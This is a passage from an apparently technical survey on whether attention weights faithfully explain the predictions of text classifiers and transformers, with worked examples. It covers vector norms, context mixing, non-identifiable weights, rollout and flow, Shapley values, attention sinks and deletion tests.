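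On a standard set of grammatical sentences, the size of the gradient worked moderately well for two of the models. Its shares were 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.32 for Mistral, compared with 0.53 for a random order. On book titles it did worse than a random order, with 0.34 compared with 0.21 for Llama 2, and 0.26 compared with 0.15 for Mistral. The kind of evidence mattered more than how natural the text was. Replacing the rather nonsensical grammatical sentences with natural ones did not change which method, if either, Serrano would recommend for each model.

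In their work on masking, Madsen and colleagues conclude from Bastings and colleagues' findings that tests with planted evidence cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful for another model or dataset. This applies more to successes than to failures, because a pass covers only the model and the kind of evidence tested. When attention misses a word that a model must have used, as in the beer reviews, researchers cannot assume that it will find such words elsewhere. They can cover more cases by varying the planted task, for instance with synthetic tables of numbers whose difficulty they control.

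Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on planted evidence before using it to analyse a real model. A hospital worried that its X-ray model relies on time stamps could add its own stamps to X-rays with reassigned labels, train a new model that has to rely on those stamps, and check whether the heatmaps highlight them. If they don't, the hospital shouldn't be reassured when the real model's heatmaps highlight no time stamps.

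## Why a large weight can go with a small influence

Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on altered beer reviews. The classifiers put about 90% of their attention on words that carried no information about the label, yet predicted the label almost perfectly. This is possible because an attention weight sets only a position's share of an average. The effect of that share also depends on the vector the encoder produced at that position and on how the output layer uses the average.

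### The weight multiplies a vector

Because the average is a sum, the number that the small classifier's output layer converts into a probability splits into one term per position:

$$z = \theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The number $s_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ before weighting. If $s_t$ is close to zero, the position adds little to the result even when its weight is large.

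Suppose the words of the review "tedious overlong film" contribute 0.1, 1.0 and −2, and positive numbers favour the label "negative". With the earlier attention weights, $z$ is about 0.13, which corresponds to a 53% probability of "negative". The table shows the effect of deleting each word at the attention layer and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1.

| Deleted word | Attention weight | Contribution before weighting | New value of z | Change |
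|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.19 | +0.06 |
| overlong | 0.245 | 1.0 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| film | 0.090 | −2 | 0.34 | +0.21 |

"Tedious" has two-thirds of the attention and the least influence. Deleting "overlong", which has a quarter of the attention, changes the predicted label. Multiplying the earlier formula for deletions by $\theta$ gives the change in the result:

$$z' - z = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(z - s_i)$$

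The fraction is largest for "tedious", but its contribution of 0.1 is so close to the average of 0.13 that deleting the word barely changes the prediction. If every position had the same contribution, no deletion would change the prediction, however uneven the weights were.

In a transformer, the weights multiply transformed copies of the vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of attention at position $i$ as

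$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the incoming vector at position $j$ and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ hold learned numbers. They propose measuring each position by the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by the weight alone.

They applied this measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, but in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

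The correction matters most for tokens with little meaning of their own. BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where one text ends and the next begins. Earlier studies had found that these separators receive large attention weights, but that changing the weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger a separator's weight, the shorter its vector tends to be, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Their results support an earlier hypothesis that BERT puts weight on separators when a head has no useful information to collect. The weights must sum to 1, so the unused weight has to go somewhere, and short vectors add little to the head's output. *Contribution Weights* reports a similar effect for the first token in large language models.

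BERT also tends to give common words shorter vectors, which reduces their influence. A word's rarity correlated with the length of its vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06). A heatmap of attention weights could therefore show "the" and a rare word in the same shade even though the rare word contributed much more.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to match German words with their English translations. In the best layer, the length of the weighted vector had an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for the weights alone. The end-of-sentence token caused some of the difference, since it often had a large weight and a short vector. The error rate is based on matches made by people, so this result is evidence that the new measure is more plausible, but it doesn't show that the measure is more faithful.

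Length also leaves out direction. The weighted contributions of "overlong" and "film" are 0.245 and −0.180, so they largely cancel out, but their lengths alone would not show this. *Contribution Weights* (2026) accounts for direction by multiplying the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by how well its direction matches the output of the attention layer. In tests that intervened on several language models, this product identified critical tokens better than attention-based measures did. However, it describes only the output of one attention layer, and later layers may not use all of it.

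### The vector at a position is not the word

The deletions in the example remove positions, and the vector at the first position need not represent only "tedious". As a simplification, suppose that the encoder mixes the words' original vectors $x_s$ in fixed proportions $m_{ts}$. The average is then

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \sum_s m_{ts}\, x_s = \sum_s \Big( \sum_t \alpha_t m_{ts} \Big) x_s$$

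The expression in brackets is the word's real share of the average. If the first vector is 20% "tedious" and 80% "overlong", and the other two vectors contain only their own words, the real shares are 0.133 for "tedious", 0.777 for "overlong" and 0.090 for "film". The heatmap would still shade "tedious" darkest.

Real encoders are not this simple, but researchers can estimate the mixing with gradients. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, did this for BERT. For the vector $h_j$ at position $j$ in a given layer, they define the contribution of input word $i$ as

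$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

This is word $i$'s share of the vector's total sensitivity to the input. They measured it on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens each. After the first layer, a word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases.

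The original word still contributes to its vector. With 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so 10.7% is about six times as much. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original word from the final layer's vector, and it picked the right word from those in the input 93% of the time. So a vector can keep enough information to identify its word even when it is mostly sensitive to other words. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that it is unclear whether vectors in later layers correspond to individual words in any stable sense. The 93% suggests that in BERT they mostly do, but identifying a vector's word doesn't show what else the vector contains.

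Much of the mixing is local. Near neighbours contributed most in every layer of BERT, although distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. A heatmap may therefore often highlight the right phrase but the wrong word within it. That error would be tolerable in a long review, but not in a sentence where the prediction depends on whether "not" comes before "good".

Sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, does not necessarily make the important words easier to identify. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three text classification tasks. According to a survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the study used LSTMs and transformers, and checked whether each internal vector depended mainly on one input word or on many. The relationship between words and the vectors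 at their positions was weak with both sparse and ordinary attention. If each vector contains information from many words, giving weight to only a few positions does not narrow the input to a few words. Sparse weights also correlated less well with other measures of importance.

Mixing probably explains much of the evidence against attention in BiLSTMs. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed far better with gradients when the encoder processed each word separately. Some researchers have since changed the training to tie each vector more closely to its own word. But mixing can't explain all of the evidence, because attention also missed important elements in some of Haab and colleagues' models, which encoded every element separately.

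### Different weights with the same average

The later parts of the model receive only the weighted average, and many sets of weights can produce the same average. If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 1, even though the first set leaves out the middle position and the second uses only that position.

Brunner and colleagues worked out when this happens in a transformer. Let $d_s$ be the number of tokens in the text and $d_v$ the length of the value vectors in one attention head, which is 64 in BERT. The rows of a matrix $T$ hold the transformed vectors that the head averages. If the head's weights for one position are $a$, then changing them to $a + \tilde{a}$ leaves the output the same, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, whenever

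$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \tilde{a}_t = 0$$

The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, so these conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations for $d_s$ unknowns. This leaves at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can move. The new weights must also be non-negative, but the softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. For any text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output from a BERT head. Brunner and colleagues call such weights non-identifiable because the output does not determine them.

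The values 0, 1 and 2 are the smallest case, with $d_s = 3$, $d_v = 1$ and a single free direction, (1, −2, 1). The same reasoning applies to the small two-label classifier, whose prediction depends only on the number $z$. Any text of three or more words therefore has other weights that give exactly the same prediction. In the "tedious overlong film" example, weights of 0, 0.710 and 0.290 also give a $z$ of 0.13. The softmax can't produce an exact zero but can get arbitrarily close, so the word with two-thirds of the attention could have had almost none and the prediction would have been practically the same.

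This helps explain why Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights so easily, but the proof alone guarantees only that small changes are possible. If almost all the weight is on one position, the weights may be able to change only slightly before one of the others becomes negative.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof covers only the averaging and ignores how the head computes its weights. The head multiplies queries by keys, which for a whole text produces a square table of scores. The rank of this table (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed the length of the key vectors, which is usually also 64. For each IMDB review they tested (66 to 128 tokens long), Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights. All of these tables met Brunner and colleagues'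 conditions, but they would have required scores of a higher rank than the head can produce.

Attention weights in transformers are therefore more identifiable than the proof suggests, though Bhardwaj and colleagues agree that they can still fail to be unique. Their argument resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace used weights that no single model had been shown to produce. Their argument is weaker for the small classifier, which has one query and therefore one row of scores. A single row always has a rank of at most 1, so the limit on rank doesn't exclude any alternative weights.

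Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the value vectors had 512 entries instead of 64. The weights were then unique for IMDB reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy did not drop. But unique weights can still belong to short vectors or to vectors that mostly carry information from other words. They are also unique only for a given head output, which the model may later reduce to a single number.

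Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the average. Before Naim and Asher proposed efficient attention, Brunner and colleagues did this with effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{N}(a), \qquad N = \{\tilde{a} : \tilde{a}\,T = 0\}$$

The projection finds the part of $a$ that lies in $N$, the set of changes that $T$ turns into zero, and removing this part leaves the effective attention. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both become (0, 0.2, 0.4). In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. Effective attention lacked the peak on separators that raw attention showed in the middle layers, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little.

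Effective weights need not sum to 1, and some can be negative. Naim and Asher's efficient attention makes the weights sum to 1 by also requiring the removed part to sum to zero, and it turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Efficient weights can still be negative, so they are not always a proper distribution. With the same three values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. This contradicts Naim and Asher's claim to have proved that efficient weights are never negative.

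A more basic problem is that both corrections depend only on the average and the vectors, so they discard which weights the model used. In the example, the middle position receives an efficient weight of 1/3 whether the model gave it all the attention or none. The corrected weights are one set that produces the output, but they may not be the set the model used.

### Weights that carry the label

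In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) identify a cause that arises in training, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. The attention component often has access to the whole text before it assigns any weights. If it can already classify a review as positive, it can pass this on through the pattern of the weights. In their extreme example, the attention component gives a large weight to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the model can then predict the label from the position of the large weight, whatever the words are.

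To show that such shortcuts occur, they added four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The attention component could use the whole review to compute its weights, but could place them only on the review's first five tokens and the four default tokens. Since the default tokens were the same in every review, they carried no information about sentiment. When the later part of the model only added up the weighted vectors, 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews went to "A", and 93.4% of the attention in negative reviews went to "B", "C" and "D" together.

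If "A" contributes 1 to the output, "B" contributes −1 and all other tokens contribute nothing, the output is $z = \alpha_A - \alpha_B$, so the weights alone determine the prediction. The model needed only a slight initial difference between the tokens. In the word vectors that Bai and colleagues used, "A" happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three were slightly closer to "bad".

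A deletion test would not expose this shortcut. Removing "A" from the average would change the prediction a great deal, so its large weight would match its large influence. But "A" has that influence because the attention component highlights it, and the heatmap would not show which words in the review led the component to do so.

Bai and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. The part of the model after the attention layer learns to predict the label from a text $X$ seen through a mask $M$, which is a set of attention weights. They compare the masks to treatments in a medical trial. If the masks were random, the model would learn how the highlighted words relate to the label. In ordinary training, the attention layer computes each mask from the text, so the masks are related to the labels from the start. Bai and colleagues give the example of uranium miners, who may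 live as long as other people because mines employ unusually strong workers, not because uranium is harmless. In the same way, a mask that the model uses mainly for positive reviews becomes evidence of a positive label, whichever words it highlights.

They propose two remedies. The first is to train the later part of the model with random masks, freeze it, and only then train the attention component. The second is to keep ordinary training but multiply each example's loss by

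$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ the mask. A second classifier estimates how well the mask predicts the label. If half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with a certain mask are, a positive review with that mask gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a negative one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. After this correction, the mask alone no longer helps to predict the label.

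The table shows the total attention given to the default tokens, depending on whether the later part of the model was a simple sum or a neural network that takes word order into account.

| Later part of the model | Reviews | Ordinary training | Random masks first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Simple sum | negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
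| Neural network | positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Neural network | negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

Both remedies greatly reduced the attention on default tokens in three of the four rows. With the neural network, reweighting slightly increased this attention for positive reviews, but it also made the totals for positive and negative reviews almost equal. Since the method is meant to make the masks independent of the labels, this is arguably a success, even though a fifth of the attention still goes to meaningless tokens.

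There are too many possible masks to cover by random sampling, and most of them are useless, especially for images. Reweighting assumes that the text influences which masks appear in training only through the label. It also requires a good estimate of $P(y \mid m)$, which keeps changing during training.

These weaknesses appeared when Bai and colleagues applied the remedies to L2X, a method that trains a selector to pick a few words or pixels that explain another model's prediction. They measured how often that model made the same prediction from the selected parts alone. When the selector also received the model's original prediction, the score on IMDB was only 48.8%. Training with random masks raised it to 97.1%, and reweighting raised it to 94.3%. On images of handwritten digits, random masks lowered the score from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. A high score means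 the selected parts are enough for the model to make the same prediction, but the model may have relied on other parts when it had the whole input.

The experiment with default tokens shows that attention weights can encode the label, but not how often they do so in practice. Its design encourages this shortcut, because the first five tokens of a review rarely reveal the sentiment and the attention component has access to the rest. Still, when weights from a BiLSTM improved a simple network's predictions in Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test, some of the improvement could have come from the pattern of the weights rather than the words they emphasized.

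### Three explanations of one model

Most comparisons between attention and post-hoc methods are experimental. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) instead derives formulas for the explanations, using a model simple enough to make this possible. The model has one attention layer with $K$ heads and no encoder before it, so context mixing plays no part.

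Each token has a vector $x_t$ that represents the word and its position. Each head turns it into a key $k_t = W_k x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_v x_t$. A query $q$, which comes from a special classification token, determines the score $e_t = q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the keys, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$. The output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(i)} s_t^{(i)}, \qquad s_t^{(i)} = \theta^{(i)} \cdot v_t^{(i)}$$

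and its sign decides the label. Lopardo and colleagues trained this model on IMDB. An attention explanation gives each token the average of its weights over the heads, or the largest of them. The two can differ a lot, because the heads often focus on different parts of the text.

For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to a token's vector is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top \theta + \frac{s_t - f(x)}{\sqrt{m}}\, W_k^\top q \,\right]$$

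The first term is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of changing the weight, which Jain and Wallace excluded from their gradients. Like the formula for deletions, the second term contains the difference between the token's contribution and the current output. The attention weight multiplies both terms, which helps explain why attention correlates with some gradient-based measures. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

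The gradient is a vector, so researchers have to reduce it to one number per token. They can take its length, which loses the sign, or multiply it by the token's own vector. In this model, the second method, called gradient times input, gives

$$x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t \left[\, s_t + (s_t - f(x))\, e_t \,\right]$$

The version of LIME that Lopardo and colleagues study masks words by replacing them with a placeholder. They show that, for long texts without repeated words, its coefficient for a word is approximately

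$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left( \alpha_t s_t - \alpha_t^{\circ} s_t^{\circ} \right)$$

where the circles mark the attention weight and contribution that a placeholder would have at the same position if the whole text consisted of placeholders. In their experiments the approximation also worked well for texts of a few dozen tokens.

The table applies these formulas to "tedious overlong film", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the same contributions as before, and a placeholder that contributes nothing. Three words are too few for the LIME approximation to be accurate, so the LIME row only illustrates the formula. The last row shows how much the output falls when a word is deleted, so a positive number means that the word supports the label "negative".

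| Explanation | tedious | overlong | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| LIME formula | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Fall in output after deletion | −0.06 | 0.28 | −0.21 |

Attention ranks "tedious" first, while every other method ranks it last. The other methods agree on the order, but LIME gives "tedious" a positive coefficient because its contribution is above zero, and deletion gives it a negative value because its contribution is slightly below the average. Neither value is wrong, since LIME compares the word with a placeholder and deletion compares it with the rest of the text. A word that has about the same effect as the placeholder gets a LIME coefficient near zero, so the coefficients depend on the choice of placeholder.

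Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods capture more useful insights than attention weights do, mainly because these methods take the output layer into account. If $s_t$ is zero, the output layer cancels the token's contribution, yet an attention heatmap may still show the token in the darkest shade. Their formulas support this conclusion about raw weights. But the product $\alpha_t s_t$ appears in both the LIME formula and gradient times input, and anyone can compute it directly from the model. In this simple model, the main fault is showing $\alpha_t$ without $s_t$, which can be corrected without a post-hoc method. With an encoder that mixes words, $\alpha_t s_t$ would describe a position rather than a word.

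The factor $s_t$ also gives the sign of a word's influence, which attention weights can't show because the softmax makes them all positive. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, every method highlighted the word "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as counting against a positive rating. Common tests of faithfulness may not detect this problem, since Liu and colleagues found that the existing metrics they compared could not check whether an explanation has the right sign.

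In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) try to recover negative values by leaving out the softmax and using the raw scores as the explanation. The resulting negative numbers don't show which words count against the prediction, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −1, −2 and −3 would lead to the same prediction as scores of 2, 1 and 0, so a word's score could change from positive to negative without changing what the model does with the word.

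## Attention in transformers and large language models

The small classifiers in most of the earlier experiments compute one set of attention weights per text, while transformers compute many. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, so it produces 672 attention maps, each with a separate set of weights for every token. For a text of 100 tokens, this makes about 3.4 million weights. Anyone drawing a heatmap has to choose a layer, a head (or a way of combining heads) and the token whose weights to display.

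Information also travels around attention. A transformer layer adds the output of its heads to the vector that was already at a position:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

The first term is the residual connection, which carries the old vector past the attention heads unchanged. The function $f^{(h)}$ is the transformation that head $h$ applies to each vector before averaging. A heatmap shows only $\alpha$, so it leaves out how much of the result comes from $x_i$ and what each head extracts from the positions it attends to. For example, two heads could both put all their weight on "Paris", while one extracts that it is a city and the other that it is in France. After attention, a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position and adds its output to that vector.

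Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. An answer of 50 tokens therefore involves 50 predictions, each with its own attention weights.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of combining the maps into one score per input token. Attention rollout, the simpler method, treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It has three steps:

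1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer $l$, which gives a table $W_l$ with one row for each attending position.
2. Account for the residual connection by mixing this table in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself: $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the tables of all $L$ layers: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.

The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a final vector, then adds the products. For three tokens and two layers, each score is a sum of three products, one for each position the information could pass through, as Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) show in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*.

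Suppose a sentiment classifier reads a classification token followed by "tedious film" and predicts the sentiment from the classification token's final vector. In layer 2, the classification token's attention weights are 0.1 on itself, 0.3 on "tedious" and 0.6 on "film". The table shows all the rows needed for the calculation, after the residual correction.

| Attending position | Classification token | tedious | film |
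|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, tedious | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, film | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The rollout score of "tedious" is 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.365. The same calculation gives "film" about 0.228 and the classification token about 0.408. The raw layer 2 weight on "film" is twice that on "tedious", but rollout ranks "tedious" higher because layer 1 had already mixed much of "tedious" into the vector at "film".

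Rollout therefore corrects for some of the mixing that makes heatmaps of words unreliable. But it assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of each vector, and it does not account for how the heads transform the vectors they average. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, list value vectors, feed-forward networks and normalisation steps among the components that rollout omits. Rollout also does not use the model's output, so it gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain.

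### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same corrected weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the most that could flow between it and the final vector without exceeding any capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "tedious" can send 0.20 through the classification token, 0.15 through its own position and 0.30 through "film", for a total of 0.65. "Film" gets 0.45. These scores need not sum to 1, because the method calculates each token's maximum separately. In deeper networks, paths can share pipes, so their capacities can't simply be added, and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

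Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For example, "the key to the cabinets" needs a singular verb because of "key". Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with a placeholder, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the attention scores. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two, averaged over 2,000 sentences, for the classification token's scores at each layer.

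| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are both much better than raw attention in the last layer. However, raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors still represent single words, does almost as well as either. The advantage of rollout and flow also nearly disappeared on a harder case, DistilBERT classifying the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This result fits the low correlations that Neely and colleagues found between rollout and five other methods on DistilBERT.

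Flow is also slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long takes 16 times as long to process. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. It also pointed out that Abnar and Zuidema had compared their methods with only one other attribution method, raw attention.

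### Which scores are Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave flow a theoretical defence. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. If $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ achieves, the Shapley value of player $i$ is its average contribution over all $n!$ orders in which the players could join:

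$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Players who never change the payoff get a value of zero, and players who always change it by the same amount get equal values. Suppose a review contains "tedious" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a payoff of 1. Each word contributes 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The leave-one-out importance of both words is zero.

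Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that flow scores can be Shapley values if the players are all positions in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They argue that attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that attention weights are not Shapley values is too strong. Any list of scores gives the Shapley values of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Their proof excludes this game by assuming that when a position is removed, the remaining positions take over its share of attention.

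A different problem with their positive claim is that they calculate the flow once for the whole network and assume that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, so each should have a Shapley value of 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign 0.5 to one and nothing to the other.

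Metzger and colleagues avoid this by calculating each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum. They acknowledge that the scores are then Shapley values only trivially. In their example each token would get 0.5, and the total would be twice what the network can carry. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that maximum-flow problems often have more than one solution in practice. They add a penalty to the calculation so that only one solution remains.

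None of these repairs makes attention flow faithful. A Shapley value is only as informative as its payoff, and this payoff depends only on the attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence, but the calculation doesn't use the model's prediction.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

In many language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation, also given for separators in BERT, is that a head with nothing useful to collect puts its weight on a token whose short vector adds little to the output. The first token suits this role because the causal mask makes it the only position that every other token can attend to.

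Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered an attention sink while measuring how attention falls with distance. In three models, mean attention to a token 95 positions back was 9% to 19% of its level at five positions back. At 100 positions back, where their sampling could land on the first token, it was 9 to 29 times the level at 95. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was almost four times the level at five positions back. They excluded the 100-position distance from their analysis.

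Attention sinks can make heatmaps misleading in two ways. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.80 to the first token and 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 to three other words. A heatmap that shades all four weights on one scale makes the three words look irrelevant. If a developer hides the first token and rescales the rest, the three words get 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the one with 0.60 seems to dominate. The rescaled heatmap conceals that the head may have contributed very little to the prediction.

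Rollout makes the problem worse, even in a model without a learned sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it in the matrix product stays there. For example, suppose a causal mask is applied to three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, the third token's rollout scores are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After twelve layers, 94% of the score is on the first token, even though no layer gives it more attention than the other available tokens.

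Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only models without a mask, warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues correct flow by dividing each token's flow by a number that depends on its position, chosen so that equal weights everywhere produce equal scores. This removes the effect of the mask but leaves any sink the model has learned.

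### Giving function words more attention

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether shifting attention changes what language models do. They studied function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, which might help a model carry information across a clause. They added a bias $\delta$ to the attention score of every such token, in all layers and heads, before the softmax. If these tokens help because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should improve the model's use of context.

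At the largest bias, $\delta = 2$, the mean attention weight on function tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This is a relative increase, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and they checked it only for tokens five positions back. The effects were small or inconsistent:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.
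- LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, and that average attention describes how a model processes text but does not control it. This view fits the results of a separate experiment, in which inserting commas at likely clause boundaries disturbed predictions less than inserting random words did.

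The conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight, relative to unbiased tokens, by about 7.4. Within a single head, this would raise function words' share of the weight by less than a quarter only if they already held more than three-quarters of it. That is hard to reconcile with a strong sink, so the strength of the intervention is unclear. The outcome is also hard to interpret because Dangal and Shakya report it in percentage points of "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance, and they give no separate measure of the model's answers in their description of the experiment.

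Dangal and Shakya's retrieval test measures the models' answers. The models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. This is what the decline in attention would predict, since attention falls more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Their better evidence that attention does not predict retrieval is that both models did worse at 10 tokens (about 36%) than at 80, where attention is much lower. That comparison is imperfect, since the longer distance also separated the facts from each other.

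The experiment tests whether more attention to a whole class of words helps a model in general. A null result would not settle whether heatmaps are useful, because they are meant to show which tokens mattered for one prediction.

### Deletion tests for language models

Explanations of language models can be tested by removing words, as with classifiers. One recent version removes each word with a probability that depends on the score the explanation gives it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods do better on this test if they give high scores to many words. On IMDB reviews, the test kept an average of 80 tokens with random scores and 17 with attention scores. Random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052) only because the model received more text.

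Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

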